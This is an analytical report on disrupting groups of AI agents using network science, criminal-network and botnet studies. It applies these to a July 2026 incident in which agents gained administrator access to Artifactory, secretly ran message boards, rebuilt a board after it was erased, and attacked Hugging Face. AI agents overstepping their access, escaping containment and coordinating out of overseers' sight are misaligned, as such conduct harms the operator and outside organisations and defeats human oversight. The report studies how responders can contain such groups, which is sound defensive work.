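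The trial shows that A influences B, but not whether it does so directly or through another agent, C. To test a single channel, an operator can block it and leave everything else unchanged. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) do this for designed teams. They run a team on a task, block one agent's messages to one other agent, and run it again with the same prompts and settings. A channel's contribution is the team's original score minus its score with the channel blocked. Because the final score can be too crude to show a difference, they also run each version five times and check whether blocking the channel makes the answers less consistent.

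Li and colleagues want to find links that a team can do without, so they count only those whose loss makes the result worse. An investigator would need to count the other links too, since an agent that misleads its peers still influences them. Blocking links one at a time can also miss influence, because if B gets the same information from both A and C, cutting either link alone changes nothing.

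The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of agents. Testing every possible directed link among 1,200 agents, with five runs per link, would take about 7.2 million runs of the whole population. An investigator would have to use other evidence to choose a few links to test, or block whole groups of links first and look more closely only at the groups where blocking changes something.

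An investigator can sometimes run such a test after the event. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes software that records every request to a model or tool, the response, the order and dependencies of these events, and the settings needed to restart the system. With such a recording, an investigator could change one message and rerun what followed. The responses recorded after that point may no longer fit, so the models would have to produce new ones. Their answers vary from run to run, so the investigator would also need several reruns without the change for comparison.

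METR could not do this for the July incident, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the agents and blocked its own researchers from using it. METR's account of who influenced whom therefore depends on messages, the agents' reasoning and the order of events.

### Which positions matter most?

An observer with a map of links can rank members by degree, betweenness or downstream reach (the number of agents that a member's instructions can eventually affect). These rankings matter most when someone plans to stop a group by removing its central members.

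Degree and reach can give very different impressions of the same agent. METR estimates that the agent it identified as a key coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while active. But agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The sample is small (the true share could be from about 15% to 49%), but it suggests that counting only direct assignments would have understated the coordinator's influence.

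A single missing or false link can also distort reach badly. In the six-agent network described earlier, E instructs D, D instructs A, A instructs B and C, and F is unconnected. E has the greatest reach, with four agents. If the record omits the link from D to A, E's reach falls to one and D's to zero. A, with a reach of two, then comes first on all three measures, and E, the real coordinator, looks unimportant. If an observer instead wrongly adds a link from F to E, F appears to reach all five other agents. Degree is steadier, because one missing or false link changes an agent's degree by at most one.

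Social scientists have studied this problem in networks of people. *The stability of centrality measures when networks are sampled* (Costenbader and Valente, 2003) recalculated centrality in real social networks from smaller and smaller samples of their members. As the samples shrank, the results differed more from those for the full network. Some measures changed faster than others, and the number of incoming links was among the more stable. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) added and deleted members and links at random in artificial networks. Accuracy declined smoothly as errors increased, and the measures compared, including degree and betweenness, responded in similar ways.

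A smooth decline would let an observer estimate how far to trust a ranking, but the decline is smooth only if the errors are random, and gaps in records of AI agents often aren't random. The 285 transcripts that OpenAI first selected did not include the agent that first posted a key for signing messages, although METR describes it as an important coordinator on 13 July. Any ranking based on those transcripts would have left out that agent.

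An observer can check how fragile a ranking is by deleting a tenth of the recorded links at random, recalculating, and repeating this many times. If the same few agents stay at the top, ordinary gaps in the record probably do not explain their position. If the top agents keep changing, the record is too thin to justify singling them out. The check cannot reveal a coordinator missing from the record, so the observer also needs to look for assignments with no recorded source.

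## When does removing the most connected members break up a network?

A responder with a map of a group, even an imperfect one, may hope to stop it by shutting down its best-connected agents. Network scientists have worked out when this breaks up a network whose links stay fixed. They usually treat a network as broken up once it has no giant component, meaning no sizeable share of its members can still reach one another. The threshold is the share of members a responder must remove to reach that point.

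### Random failure and targeted attack

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 members and 20,000 links. Since every link has two ends, members had four links on average in both. The researchers built one network by linking random pairs, so most members had close to four links. They built the other by adding members one at a time, each more likely to link to members that already had many links. This produced a few hubs, while the large majority of members had few links.

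They then deleted members, at random or starting with the most connected. In the network with hubs, deleting a random 5% left the average distance between members (the number of links on the shortest path) unchanged, but deleting the most connected 5% doubled it. This network broke up once they deleted the most connected 18%, but its largest component shrank only slowly under random deletion. Two real networks were even more fragile: a map of 6,209 parts of the Internet broke up when they deleted the most connected 3%, and a sample of 325,729 web pages did so at 6.7%.

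In the network without hubs, the average distance rose by about the same amount whichever way they chose the members to delete.

### The condition for a giant component

A short calculation explains these results. Suppose an observer picks a link at random, follows it to the agent at its end, and then continues along that agent's other links. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so the observer reaches them more often. An agent reached in this way has, on average, this many links:

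κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared degrees. The observer arrived along one of the agent's links, so κ − 1 links lead onwards. If κ − 1 is more than 1, each step reaches more agents than the last, and the paths spread through a sizeable part of the network. If it is less than 1, the paths soon die out. A large network with random links therefore has a giant component when κ is more than 2. This condition is named after Molloy and Reed, who found it before Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived it independently in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*.

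If a responder removes a random share f of the agents, only a share 1 − f of the onward links still lead to an agent. The network breaks up when (κ − 1)(1 − f) falls to 1, which gives the threshold:

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

When pairs are linked at random, as in the network without hubs, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, for which ⟨k²⟩ = ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩. With an average of four links, ⟨k²⟩ is 20 and κ is 5, so a responder would have to remove 75% of the agents at random to break up the network. Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of 28% for such a network, which conflicts with the formula. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a 2002 review by Albert and Barabási, gives the formula instead.

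### Why hubs matter, and when they don't

The same calculation works for targeted removal if the responder counts only the remaining agents' onward links. Suppose 200 of 10,000 agents are hubs with 102 links each, and the other 9,800 have two links each. The average is again four, but ⟨k²⟩ is 212, so κ is 53 and the threshold for random removal is 98%. Random removal mostly removes agents with only two links, and the remaining hubs keep the rest connected.

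However, the hubs hold 51% of all link ends. Once they are gone, only 49% of an ordinary agent's links still lead to another agent, and that agent has just one other link. Each link followed therefore leads to an average of 0.49 onward links. Because this is less than 1, removing 2% of the agents is enough to break up the network.

A small change to the ordinary agents reverses this result. Suppose that 100 hubs have 103 links each and the other 9,900 agents have three each, which keeps the average at four. After the responder removes the hubs, 74% of an ordinary agent's original links still lead to another ordinary agent, which has two other links. Following a link therefore leads to about 1.5 further links on average, and about 96% of the remaining agents still form one component. The responder would have to remove about a third of the whole group to break it up.

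The table gives the thresholds for these two networks and for two Poisson networks. The thresholds for targeted removal apply when the responder ranks the agents once, before removing any.

| Network | Average links per agent | Threshold, random removal | Threshold, most connected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% hubs, the rest with two links | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| 1% hubs, the rest with three links | 4 | 96% | 33% |
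| Poisson | 4 | 75% | 36% |
| Poisson | 20 | 95% | 87% |

A Poisson network has no hubs to target, because no agent has far more links than average. With 10,000 agents and an average of four links, the best-connected agent would have only about 13. Removing the most connected agents first still breaks up that network with half as many removals as choosing at random, but it makes little difference when agents have 20 links on average. Hub removal therefore works well only if the other agents have few links.

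### Heavy-tailed networks

In many real networks, degrees have a heavy tail, which means that very well-connected members are rare but still common enough to matter. Researchers often describe such networks as scale-free, meaning that their degrees follow a power law, in which the share of members with k links is proportional to k^−α. If α is 2.5, members with 20 links are almost six times as common as members with 40.

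When α is below 3, larger networks contain larger hubs, and these few members make ⟨k²⟩ grow without limit. The threshold for random removal therefore approaches 100% as the network grows. Cohen, Erez and colleagues assumed that the Internet had an α of about 2.5 and over a million members, and estimated that more than 99% of it would have to fail at random before it broke up.

Groups of AI agents are much smaller, so the limit for infinite networks is a poor guide to them. In theory, an infinite power-law network with α at 2.5 breaks up only after random removal of 100% of its members. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, simulated such networks with 100,000 members and found that they broke up at 74% or 67%, depending on the exact form of the power law. Poisson networks with the same average degrees broke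 up at 59% and 45%. The researchers conclude that the basic results are true but "much less striking than generally thought".

Removing the most connected members also deletes more links than removing the same number of members at random. Removing a random share p of the members deletes 2p − p² of the links, because a link is lost if either of the members it connects is removed. Removing 2% of the members at random therefore deletes about 4% of the links. In the example with 200 hubs, the hubs are also 2% of the members, but removing them deletes 76% of the links, which accounts for much of the effect of removing them.

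The group may also become less efficient before it breaks up. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues found that distances within the largest component increase sharply as the network approaches its threshold. Messages can still reach every member of that component, but they have to pass through many more members on the way. The threshold alone does not measure this loss or how fast the largest component shrinks. *Network resilience* (2020) describes another measure, which sums the size of the largest component over the whole attack.

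Real networks differ greatly in how well they withstand the loss of their hubs. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* gives estimated thresholds for ten of them, including these six:

| Network | Threshold, random removal | Threshold, most connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 92% | 4% |
| Protein interactions | 88% | 6% |
| Internet | 92% | 16% |
| Mobile phone calls | 78% | 20% |
| Actors | 98% | 55% |
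| Scientific citations | 96% | 76% |

The actor and citation networks have a very high average degree, which probably explains why so much of them remains connected without the hubs. *Scale-free networks resistant to intentional attacks* (2007) reports that many natural and social networks that researchers had classed as scale-free stay connected when their most connected members are removed. Because a network can survive losing its hubs, a responder should delete them from the map before removing the real agents, and check whether the other agents can still reach one another.

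### The best targets are not always the hubs

Ranking by number of links can also pick the wrong agents. No known method can quickly find the smallest set of removals that breaks up any large network, so researchers use approximations. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, score each member by its collective influence:

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1)

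Here kᵢ is the number of links that member i has, and the sum covers every member j at a chosen distance from i. If that distance is one link, the sum covers only direct neighbours. Agent A has three links, each to a hub with 40 links, so its score is 2 × (39 + 39 + 39) = 234. Agent B has 20 links, but 19 of its neighbours have no other link and the last has five links in total, so its score is 19 × 4 = 76. Removing B would cut off the 19 agents with no other link, whereas removing A might separate three large parts of the network.

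The procedure removes the member with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats until no giant component is left. Looking beyond direct neighbours gives better results but takes more computation.

Morone and Makse tested their procedure for choosing which members to remove on a network of Twitter users. Removing the number of users their procedure needed to break up the network, but choosing them by simpler rankings such as number of links, left 30 to 70% of the network connected. Those rankings needed about 50% more removals to break it up. One reason was that most of the hubs were linked to one another, so their contacts remained connected through other hubs. The procedure also did better than these rankings on a network of phone calls among 14 million people in Mexico.

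The mathematics behind the score strictly applies only to networks with few loops, which are paths that return to their start by a different route. Morone and Makse expect the score to work in real networks as long as loops are not too common. The score also needs a reliable map of the links around each agent, and missing links can distort it as they do other measures of position.

### Reaching hubs without a map

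Responders may have no map of the network. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of how diseases and computer viruses spread, notes that the most effective targeting methods require information that people rarely have. Public health researchers face this problem when they want to vaccinate the people with the most contacts. The same mathematics applies because vaccination removes a person from the network through which a disease spreads.

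Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), proposed acquaintance immunisation, which tends to find hubs without counting anyone's links. Vaccinators choose a person at random, ask for the name of one random contact, and vaccinate that contact. Someone with 50 contacts can be named by 50 people, and so is more likely to be vaccinated than someone with only one contact.

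In a star of ten agents, for example, one hub is linked to the other nine, which have no other links. Picking an agent at random finds the hub 10% of the time. Picking an agent at random and then choosing one of its neighbours at random finds the hub 90% of the time, because this fails only when the first pick is the hub.

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham calculated that the method lowers the threshold from 100% to about 25% in power-law networks with α between 2 and 3, and simulations with a million members closely matched this. Their formula gives about 10% for the earlier example with 200 hubs, where random removal needs 98% and a responder with a full map needs 2%. A random pick in that example is a hub 2% of the time, compared with 51% for a random neighbour. The gain is smaller in a Poisson network with an average of four links per member, where the threshold falls from 75% to about 60%.

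A stricter version removes only members named at least twice, which lowers the threshold further but requires more questions. Partial information about the hubs can help as much as the basic method. In an example from *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, with α at 2.5, giving an attacker just a 20% chance of knowing the best-connected 1% of members lowers the threshold from 100% to about 25%.

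A responder could apply this idea to AI agents by opening one agent's transcript at random and shutting down one of the agents it exchanged messages with. The method might suit hidden groups in particular. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham suggest that concentrating on people whom another member has named is an efficient way to break up a terrorist network. They also expect the method to be harder to manipulate than asking people how many contacts they have, since it relies on what others report. That may not hold for AI agents, which could agree to name the wrong agent.

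### A thousand agents and one shared medium

A shared medium changes what counts as a hub. Suppose 1,000 agents can communicate only through one message board, which all of them can read and write. On a map that shows only agents, each has the same number of possible links, 999, even though some post far more than others.

If a responder shuts down the 100 busiest of 1,000 agents, the other 900 can all still reach one another, and removing 500 or 900 would leave the rest just as well connected. Acquaintance immunisation, which removes random neighbours of random agents, doesn't help either, because those neighbours are also just random agents.

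The answer changes if the responder puts the board itself on the map. The network is then a star in which the board has 1,000 links and each agent has one. Removing the board cuts every link until the agents find another medium. The board is also easy to find, because any agent's transcript will show where that agent reads and writes. A ranking of agents by messages sent would never include the board.

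Removing the board works this well only if the agents have no other links. *Network Science* describes a hub with six members around it, where six extra links between the outer members are enough to keep them connected without the hub. If the 1,000 agents also have an average of two direct links each to other agents, distributed at random, about 800 of them will still form one component after the board is removed. If the average is one or fewer, no giant component will remain.

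### What the calculations assume

These thresholds measure connection, which is only a rough guide to harm. Twenty agents cut off from a group of 10,000 are too few to count as a giant component, but they may hold stolen credentials and know how to use them. In July 2026, a single agent made the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers. By contrast, connected agents may be doing what their operator wants.

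The calculations also assume that members differ only in their links. In the six-agent network described earlier, the coordinator had only one link, so removing it would barely change the map but might stop the work. If the 100 busiest agents on a shared board wrote nearly all the useful messages, shutting them down could do a lot of damage even though the other 900 could still communicate. A responder therefore needs to know what each agent contributes as well as which others it can reach.

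The most doubtful assumption for AI agents is that the links stay fixed. The formulas leave out the possibility that someone replaces a lost member, forms a new link or opens a second board. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents started a new board in Artifactory soon after a rebuild erased the old one.

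## Does removing hubs work when the rest can reorganise?

The thresholds for breaking up a network describe the moment of removal. Afterwards, the members of a real group can form new links, take over vacant jobs or recruit newcomers. A study that measures connection straight after a removal may therefore report success while one that measures the group's output a year later reports failure, and both can be right.

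The effect of removing coordinators depends largely on how fast the group replaces them. Suppose a group relies on ten coordinators and a responder removes one every hour. On average, the number of vacant posts equals the number removed per hour multiplied by the hours it takes to fill a post. If finding a replacement takes six minutes, one post is vacant a tenth of the time, and the work hardly slows. If it takes five hours, half the posts are vacant on average. If it takes more than ten hours, the group runs out of coordinators.

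### Criminal networks

Police have removed people from networks for far longer than AI developers have stopped agents, and researchers have used police records to simulate how networks recover. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises one such study, by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014). They combined intelligence gathered by a Dutch police unit between January 2008 and January 2012 with arrest records from the same region and period to map a network active in several criminal markets, then kept only the people involved in growing cannabis.

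Growing cannabis takes a chain of steps, each with its own roles. Some roles were common and easy to refill. The researchers identified three as weak points: coordinators, owners of shops that sold growing equipment, and specialists such as those who tampered with the electricity supply. They then simulated five strategies for removing people: two chose them by their position in the network, two by their skills or role, and one at random. The simulations used three different rules for how the network recovered.

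None of the five strategies disrupted the network, and some made it more efficient. According to Public Safety Canada, this happened because the network had been inefficient, with nothing forcing it to improve, until the removals made it reorganise. The study found intervention more promising against recently formed networks, and when police keep intervening for years, since reorganising exposes members to surveillance. But the simulated recovery followed rules the researchers wrote, so how well the result applies to real networks depends on whether growers find replacements in similar ways.

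*Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, explains that criminal groups often replace arrested members with people socially close to them, because criminal ties tend to grow out of family and other existing relationships. A group with many overlapping relationships has more people who could replace each member it loses.

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, let the simulated criminals make more of their own choices. Their model, which they fitted to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, has each person repeatedly weigh the gains from crime against the risks and decide whether to take part and whom to work with. In the version closest to real conditions, people could form new ties only with their contacts' contacts. Halfway through runs of 1,000 steps, the researchers arrested some people, recruited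 others as informants or gave them more social ties through reintegration programmes.

Arresting the people with the highest betweenness, meaning the brokers who connect others, reduced both crime and the number of ties at first, but the effect faded. After the interventions, crime settled as much as 50% above or below its earlier level. Some interventions increased crime while leaving fewer ties visible to the police, so a map drawn after the arrests could have wrongly suggested success. The paper is inconsistent about informants. It lists recruiting the best-connected people among the most effective measures, then states that choosing informants at random works best.

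The AlphaGalileo press release *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?* appears to be about the journal version of this work. It describes networks that break apart after key people are arrested and then regroup into smaller, more specialised units. Real events fit this pattern but do not prove it. In 2020, Operation Venetic, a joint effort by French, British and Dutch police, led to more than 800 arrests. Van Elteren and colleagues recount that Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam a few months later, and that British drug markets rebounded to record levels. But seizures depend on policing as well as trade, and nobody knows how much trade there would have been without the arrests.

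Removing key people succeeds in some simulations. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations (2017)* compared five targeted strategies with random removal, with and without adaptation. Three strategies targeted people by their position in the network, and two targeted those who had money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. Removing people by betweenness disrupted the networks in the fewest steps. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, built their simulation from 16,847 drug sales between 7,295 users of an online market. Removing the most important users worked when the simulated attack removed many of them. When the attack covered only a small part of the market, removing large numbers of barely connected users deterred more sales.

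These results contradict the Dutch ones less than they seem to. The number of steps needed to break up a network is a different measure from the amount of crime that continues a year later, and a large attack leaves fewer people to take over. Simulated police also tend to know more than real ones. Lambiotte (2025) points out that surveillance of large groups such as the Sicilian Mafia and outlaw motorcycle gangs often misses critical communications, and that police can lose or overlook intelligence on smaller groups. Real police may therefore miss some of the brokers a simulation would remove.

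### Botnets without a central server

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In older botnets, every machine took orders from a central server, so taking over the server could disable the whole network. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass orders to one another. Each keeps a list of other infected machines, contacts them regularly, drops those that stop answering and asks the rest for new addresses.

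This makes taking down single machines almost useless. Suppose each of 100,000 machines lists 50 others at random, and defenders clean 10,000 machines. The average remaining machine loses five of its 50 contacts and can replace them the next time it asks for addresses. The botnet is then a tenth smaller, but its remaining machines are as well connected as before.

GameOver Zeus, a botnet of this kind that stole banking details, had infected an estimated 500,000 to one million computers. In June 2014, the FBI and its partners in other countries filled the infected machines' lists of peers with the addresses of computers that the investigators controlled, so the machines contacted those computers instead of one another. Machines that lost their peers were programmed to check web addresses generated by a formula for commands. The investigators used court orders to take control of that route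 at the same time.

In July 2014, the US Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all active infected machines were communicating only with its substitute server. So the operation worked, at least for weeks, without identifying any hubs. But the criminals were still free, and a new version of the software without the peer-to-peer system appeared that same month.

Groups of AI agents may recover more easily than the infected machines did. Those machines could use only the two routes their programmers had given them, so closing both cut them off. Like the criminals, an AI agent that loses its usual channel can look for another, as OpenAI's agents did when they started a new message board after losing the old one.

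### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have tested how much a team of AI agents depends on its central member, mostly by corrupting agents instead of removing them. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) arranged five agents in several layouts. The agents read descriptions of real people and predicted whether each had a high income, would reoffend or would return to hospital, with 1,000 cases for each task. Each team ran on a single model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

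To corrupt an agent, the researchers replaced one of its answers with a biased one. The biased answer was always "yes" for a man and "no" for a woman, justified by a stereotype. They then counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacement. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-8B, whose decisions hardly varied between ordinary runs. Each agent heard from three others in the mesh and from all four others in the fully connected team.

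| Layout | Corrupted agents | Decisions compared | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | The centre | The four outer agents' decisions | about 27% |
| Star | The centre | The centre's final decision | about 22% |
| Star | One to three outer agents | The centre's final decision | almost none |
| Star | All four outer agents | The centre's final decision | about 13.5% |
| Chain | The first agent | The second agent's decision | about 25% |
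| Chain | The second agent | The third agent's decision | 32% |
| Fully connected | Four of the five | All decisions that could be affected | 12% |
| Mesh | Four of the five | All decisions that could be affected | 10% |

In the star, corrupting the centre a single time changed the team's final decision more often than corrupting all four outer agents did. In the mesh and the fully connected team, corrupting up to three agents had little effect. The final vote also kept many changes in individual decisions from changing the team's decision. When the researchers corrupted four mesh agents partway through the discussion, 10% of later individual decisions changed, but only 5% of the team's decisions did.

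However, the star's centre also made the final decision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having many links from the effect of deciding last. In the chain, no agent had more than two neighbours, yet for some models, corrupting an agent had more effect the closer it was to the end. With the larger Gemma model, corrupting the first agent changed 17% of later decisions and corrupting the fourth changed 30%. A change could also correct a mistake, so these percentages don't measure lost accuracy.

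The agents also spoke in a fixed order along fixed links, and none could take over the central agent's role. A corrupted agent gave one misleading answer and then answered normally, whereas a removed agent gives no answers, and its absence may alert the others. The results therefore show how far one bad answer from the centre can spread through a fixed team, but they are weak evidence about removing a hub from a group that can reorganise.

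Extra routes also helped in other experiments with fixed layouts. *ResMAS (2026)* built teams on 30 random networks and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. A hierarchical team also withstood problems better than a centralised one with the same prompts. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System (2025)* studied teams with some faulty members in several layouts, including trees, and found that teams of language-model agents were more reliable than those of traditional software agents.

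An extra branch is useful only if it already has the right information. *When Messages Go Wrong (2026)* compared flat, sequential and hierarchical teams on 1,408 sets of tasks with communication faults, using three models. The flat teams, which had an additional branch, did much better when that branch had received the necessary evidence before the fault. If the fault came earlier, the difference was small. By the same logic, losing a central agent should matter much less once it has shared its information.

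Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, provide a way to calculate the effect of timing. They studied how a false claim spreads through six kinds of agent team and list dependence on hubs as one of three weaknesses. In their model, an agent that has accepted the claim persuades each agent that hears from it with probability β per round, and an agent drops the claim with probability δ per round. A claim that few agents hold will start to spread if

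βρ > δ

The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the pattern of links lets a claim multiply. In a star with four outer agents, each linked to the centre in both directions, removing the centre lowers ρ from 2 to 0. In a group of five agents that are all linked to one another, removing any one agent only lowers ρ from 4 to 3. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for decentralised teams. With these values, βρ for the four remaining agents is 1.11, more than 40 times δ, so the claim would still spread.

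For centralised teams, the estimated value of δ was zero, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim, and eventually every agent accepted it. Removing the centre of a star early would stop a claim from spreading, but removing it later would leave the claim with every agent that had already accepted it. The same may be true of a plan or working method that a coordinator has passed on.

### The coordinators of July 2026

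The agents in the July 2026 incident could reorganise, and their records show how far they depended on particular members. About ten hours after the message board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It became one of the main coordinators. It reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and went on to send hundreds of assignments.

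METR found that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that work that began with it reached nine of 30 sampled agents. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, long-running agents that found volunteers for risky experiments. If OpenAI had shut down only the coordinator, the recruiters could have carried on.

Some work did depend on the coordinator. On 9 July, an agent proposed a way to learn how the scorer worked, and several others tried it at once, but interest then largely died out. The experiments resumed only when the coordinator made them a priority, put new agents in charge and told those agents to find volunteers. Early on 11 July, one volunteer produced a useful result, with suggestions from a dozen or more agents. Removing the coordinator on 9 July might well have prevented that result.

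The coordinator mattered less on another project. It assigned one agent to find out why the agents' environments sometimes reset, but that agent made little progress. After two large waves of resets around midnight on 11 July, other agents began to build automatic monitoring. One attempt failed, then a different agent got a system running. METR does not mention anyone assigning that agent the job.

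The founder had prepared for its replacement by passing its notes to the newly arrived coordinator. The new coordinator called the founder its "predecessor" and noted that it could skip an inspection the founder had already done. From then on, shutting down the founder would have removed very little that the group still needed. The new coordinator also soon became less important as other coordinators became more active.

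Leadership also changed with the work. The newcomer was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. One of those coordinators took on the role only after a breakthrough at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July. A responder who had ranked the agents by assignments on 10 July and removed those at the top could have missed that agent.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including that coordinator. By the morning, every central coordinator METR had identified in the attack was gone, and activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. The drop cannot be credited to the loss of the coordinators alone. METR attributes it to the loss of a large number of agents together with the lack of useful results, and some of it would have happened even if the coordinators had survived, because fewer agents were left to do the work.

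No one has publicly explained the stop. METR suspects that an outside process ended the agents, because they came from two batches with different starting times and it found none that had discussed running out of budget together. There was also little time to see whether the attack would recover, because Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. A fair test would compare stopping only the coordinators in one group with stopping the same number of randomly chosen agents in a similar group.

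The remaining agents could still coordinate. By 13 July they had returned to Artifactory, OpenAI's package repository, and gained administrator access. About 30 hours after the attack's coordinators had stopped, the agent that posted the first key for signing messages on that day was an important coordinator. So the group either already had other coordinators or found new ones quickly.

After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing system. They didn't need to meet its inventors because examples were still on the board. METR did not study this later wave, which fell outside its agreed dates, but its message counts suggest that the board never became as busy again. The record for 7 to 13 July contains more than 60,000 questions, results, ideas and coordination messages. Extending the record to 19 July adds only about 360 more, plus about 6,600 entries that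 METR could not classify. The number of agents running in those later days is not public, so the low count may reflect fewer agents rather than a weaker group.

### When hub removal is likely to work

Removing hubs is most promising when they have something that the others can't easily replace. In a criminal network this may be a skill, such as rewiring a building's electricity supply. Nearly all the agents in July were copies of one AI model. Skills are much less scarce in such a group, because any copy can do roughly what another can. But agents can still differ in what they have access to, such as working credentials, special permissions or enough budget to run for days. A responder should therefore look for agents that hold these resources, even if they have few links.

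An agent can also be hard to replace because of what it knows, but only until it shares that knowledge. An agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at about 04:40 on 11 July. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and by 06:00 the number of agents taking part was rising fast. OpenAI would have had less than an hour and a half in which removing one agent could have kept the method from the others. Agents that keep notes on a shared board soon stop depending on what any one agent knows, whereas criminals have good reasons to write little down.

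For removal to work, replacement also has to be slow. The Mafia can find a successor among an arrested member's relatives, and in July a new leader emerged within hours of a breakthrough. But an AI developer has an advantage over the police because it decides whether more agents start. The batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July gave the board new members just as the attack was beginning. If a developer removed coordinators but kept launching agents with the same model, tasks and access, it would supply the group with replacements.

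Removing all the hubs at once works better than removing them one by one. If a group needs six minutes to fill a post, removing its ten coordinators one per hour barely affects it, while removing all ten together leaves it without a coordinator for at least a few minutes. Recovery may also take longer because no experienced coordinator remains to brief the newcomers. But finding all ten is hard. If a responder has an independent 80% chance of identifying each one, the chance of identifying them all is only about 11%. On average two would remain, and either could hand its notes to a successor, as the founder did.

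## What can be done besides removing hubs, and how quickly must it happen?

A responder who can't find every coordinator, or who expects new ones to take over, can instead close or slow the shared medium, divide the population before work begins, add agents that change how the others behave, or stop every agent that runs a particular model. None of these requires a map of who leads whom, but each requires other information and has side effects.

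| Intervention | What the responder must know | Main side effect | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close or slow the medium | Every place where the agents can write | Permitted work that uses the medium stops or slows | OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory, which agents got round within three days |
| Divide the population in advance | Every service that the groups might share | Agents can't help one another with permitted work | Experiments with private stores |
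| Add agents | How the others will react to them | The new agents may strengthen the group or join it | Mathematical models and simple games |
| Stop a whole model | Which models the agents run on, and where every copy is | All other work on that model stops | OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026 |

### Closing or slowing the shared medium

OpenAI first took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt copy online at 01:16 UTC the next day. According to OpenAI, the new copy accepted fewer kinds of request and blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside websites through it failed. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again. By the end of 8 July they had also rebuilt their message board by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached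 its own systems before Hugging Face*, which covers a talk by OpenAI researchers, reports that the company had believed the problem was fixed.

OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00, probably because they counted different events. METR found that the board's founder began creating test folders about seven hours before it wrote to other agents, so OpenAI's time matches the start of the test folders. Other agents were already exchanging messages elsewhere in Artifactory by 17:00, so closing the founder's folders would not have ended the communication.

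The sources also differ on what happened to the old messages. OpenAI writes that it preserved the storage of the compromised copy. METR reports OpenAI's assurance that the switch to a new copy erased every message, and Axios reports that the company cleared the board. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI kept the old storage for its investigators and gave the agents an empty copy, but nobody has publicly confirmed that. The difference matters because the agents had to think of the idea again unless they could read the old messages and continue the first board. METR's account supports the view that they had to think of it again, since the founder turned to messaging only after hours of testing what it could do with folders.

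An empty store did not prevent a new board because the other conditions were unchanged. The research model had trained while the earlier board existed, many of its tasks were still impossible, and agents still needed some access to Artifactory to install software. The number of agents also made a new attempt likely. If only one agent in 5,000 would think of leaving a note for others, about four in a group of 20,000 would do so, and the chance that none would is below 2%. A few can be enough, because finding a note is easier than thinking of leaving one.

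A responder must find every part of a communication medium to close it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories within Artifactory that agents had used for messages. They then blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory and eventually removed Artifactory from the sandboxes altogether. These steps affected only communication through Artifactory. METR found that some agents had also shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, so the responders also had to restrict internet access.

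Slowing a medium is less disruptive, and it mainly affects large transfers. In July, agents split the average file into about 190 entries, whereas the average agent posted only about 56 questions, ideas, results and coordination messages in total between 7 and 13 July. Limiting each agent to ten entries an hour would have left most conversations unaffected, but an average file would have taken 19 hours to transfer. This would have slowed the spread of tools but done little to slow the spread of passwords, which fit in a single message.

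Such a limit works only if the operator can tell agents apart, because otherwise an agent can post under several names. Several agents could also get round it by dividing a file between them. The limit might have disrupted little ordinary work, since METR's impression from a first inspection was that fewer than 5% of the 18.8 million other entries in that part of Artifactory came from normal use. No one has tested a limit of this kind on a group of agents that is trying to get round it.

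Material that agents leave in a medium can be dangerous after the agents have gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A responder who closes a medium should therefore copy its contents for investigators, put the original out of the agents' reach and replace every key that may have passed through it.

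### Dividing the population in advance

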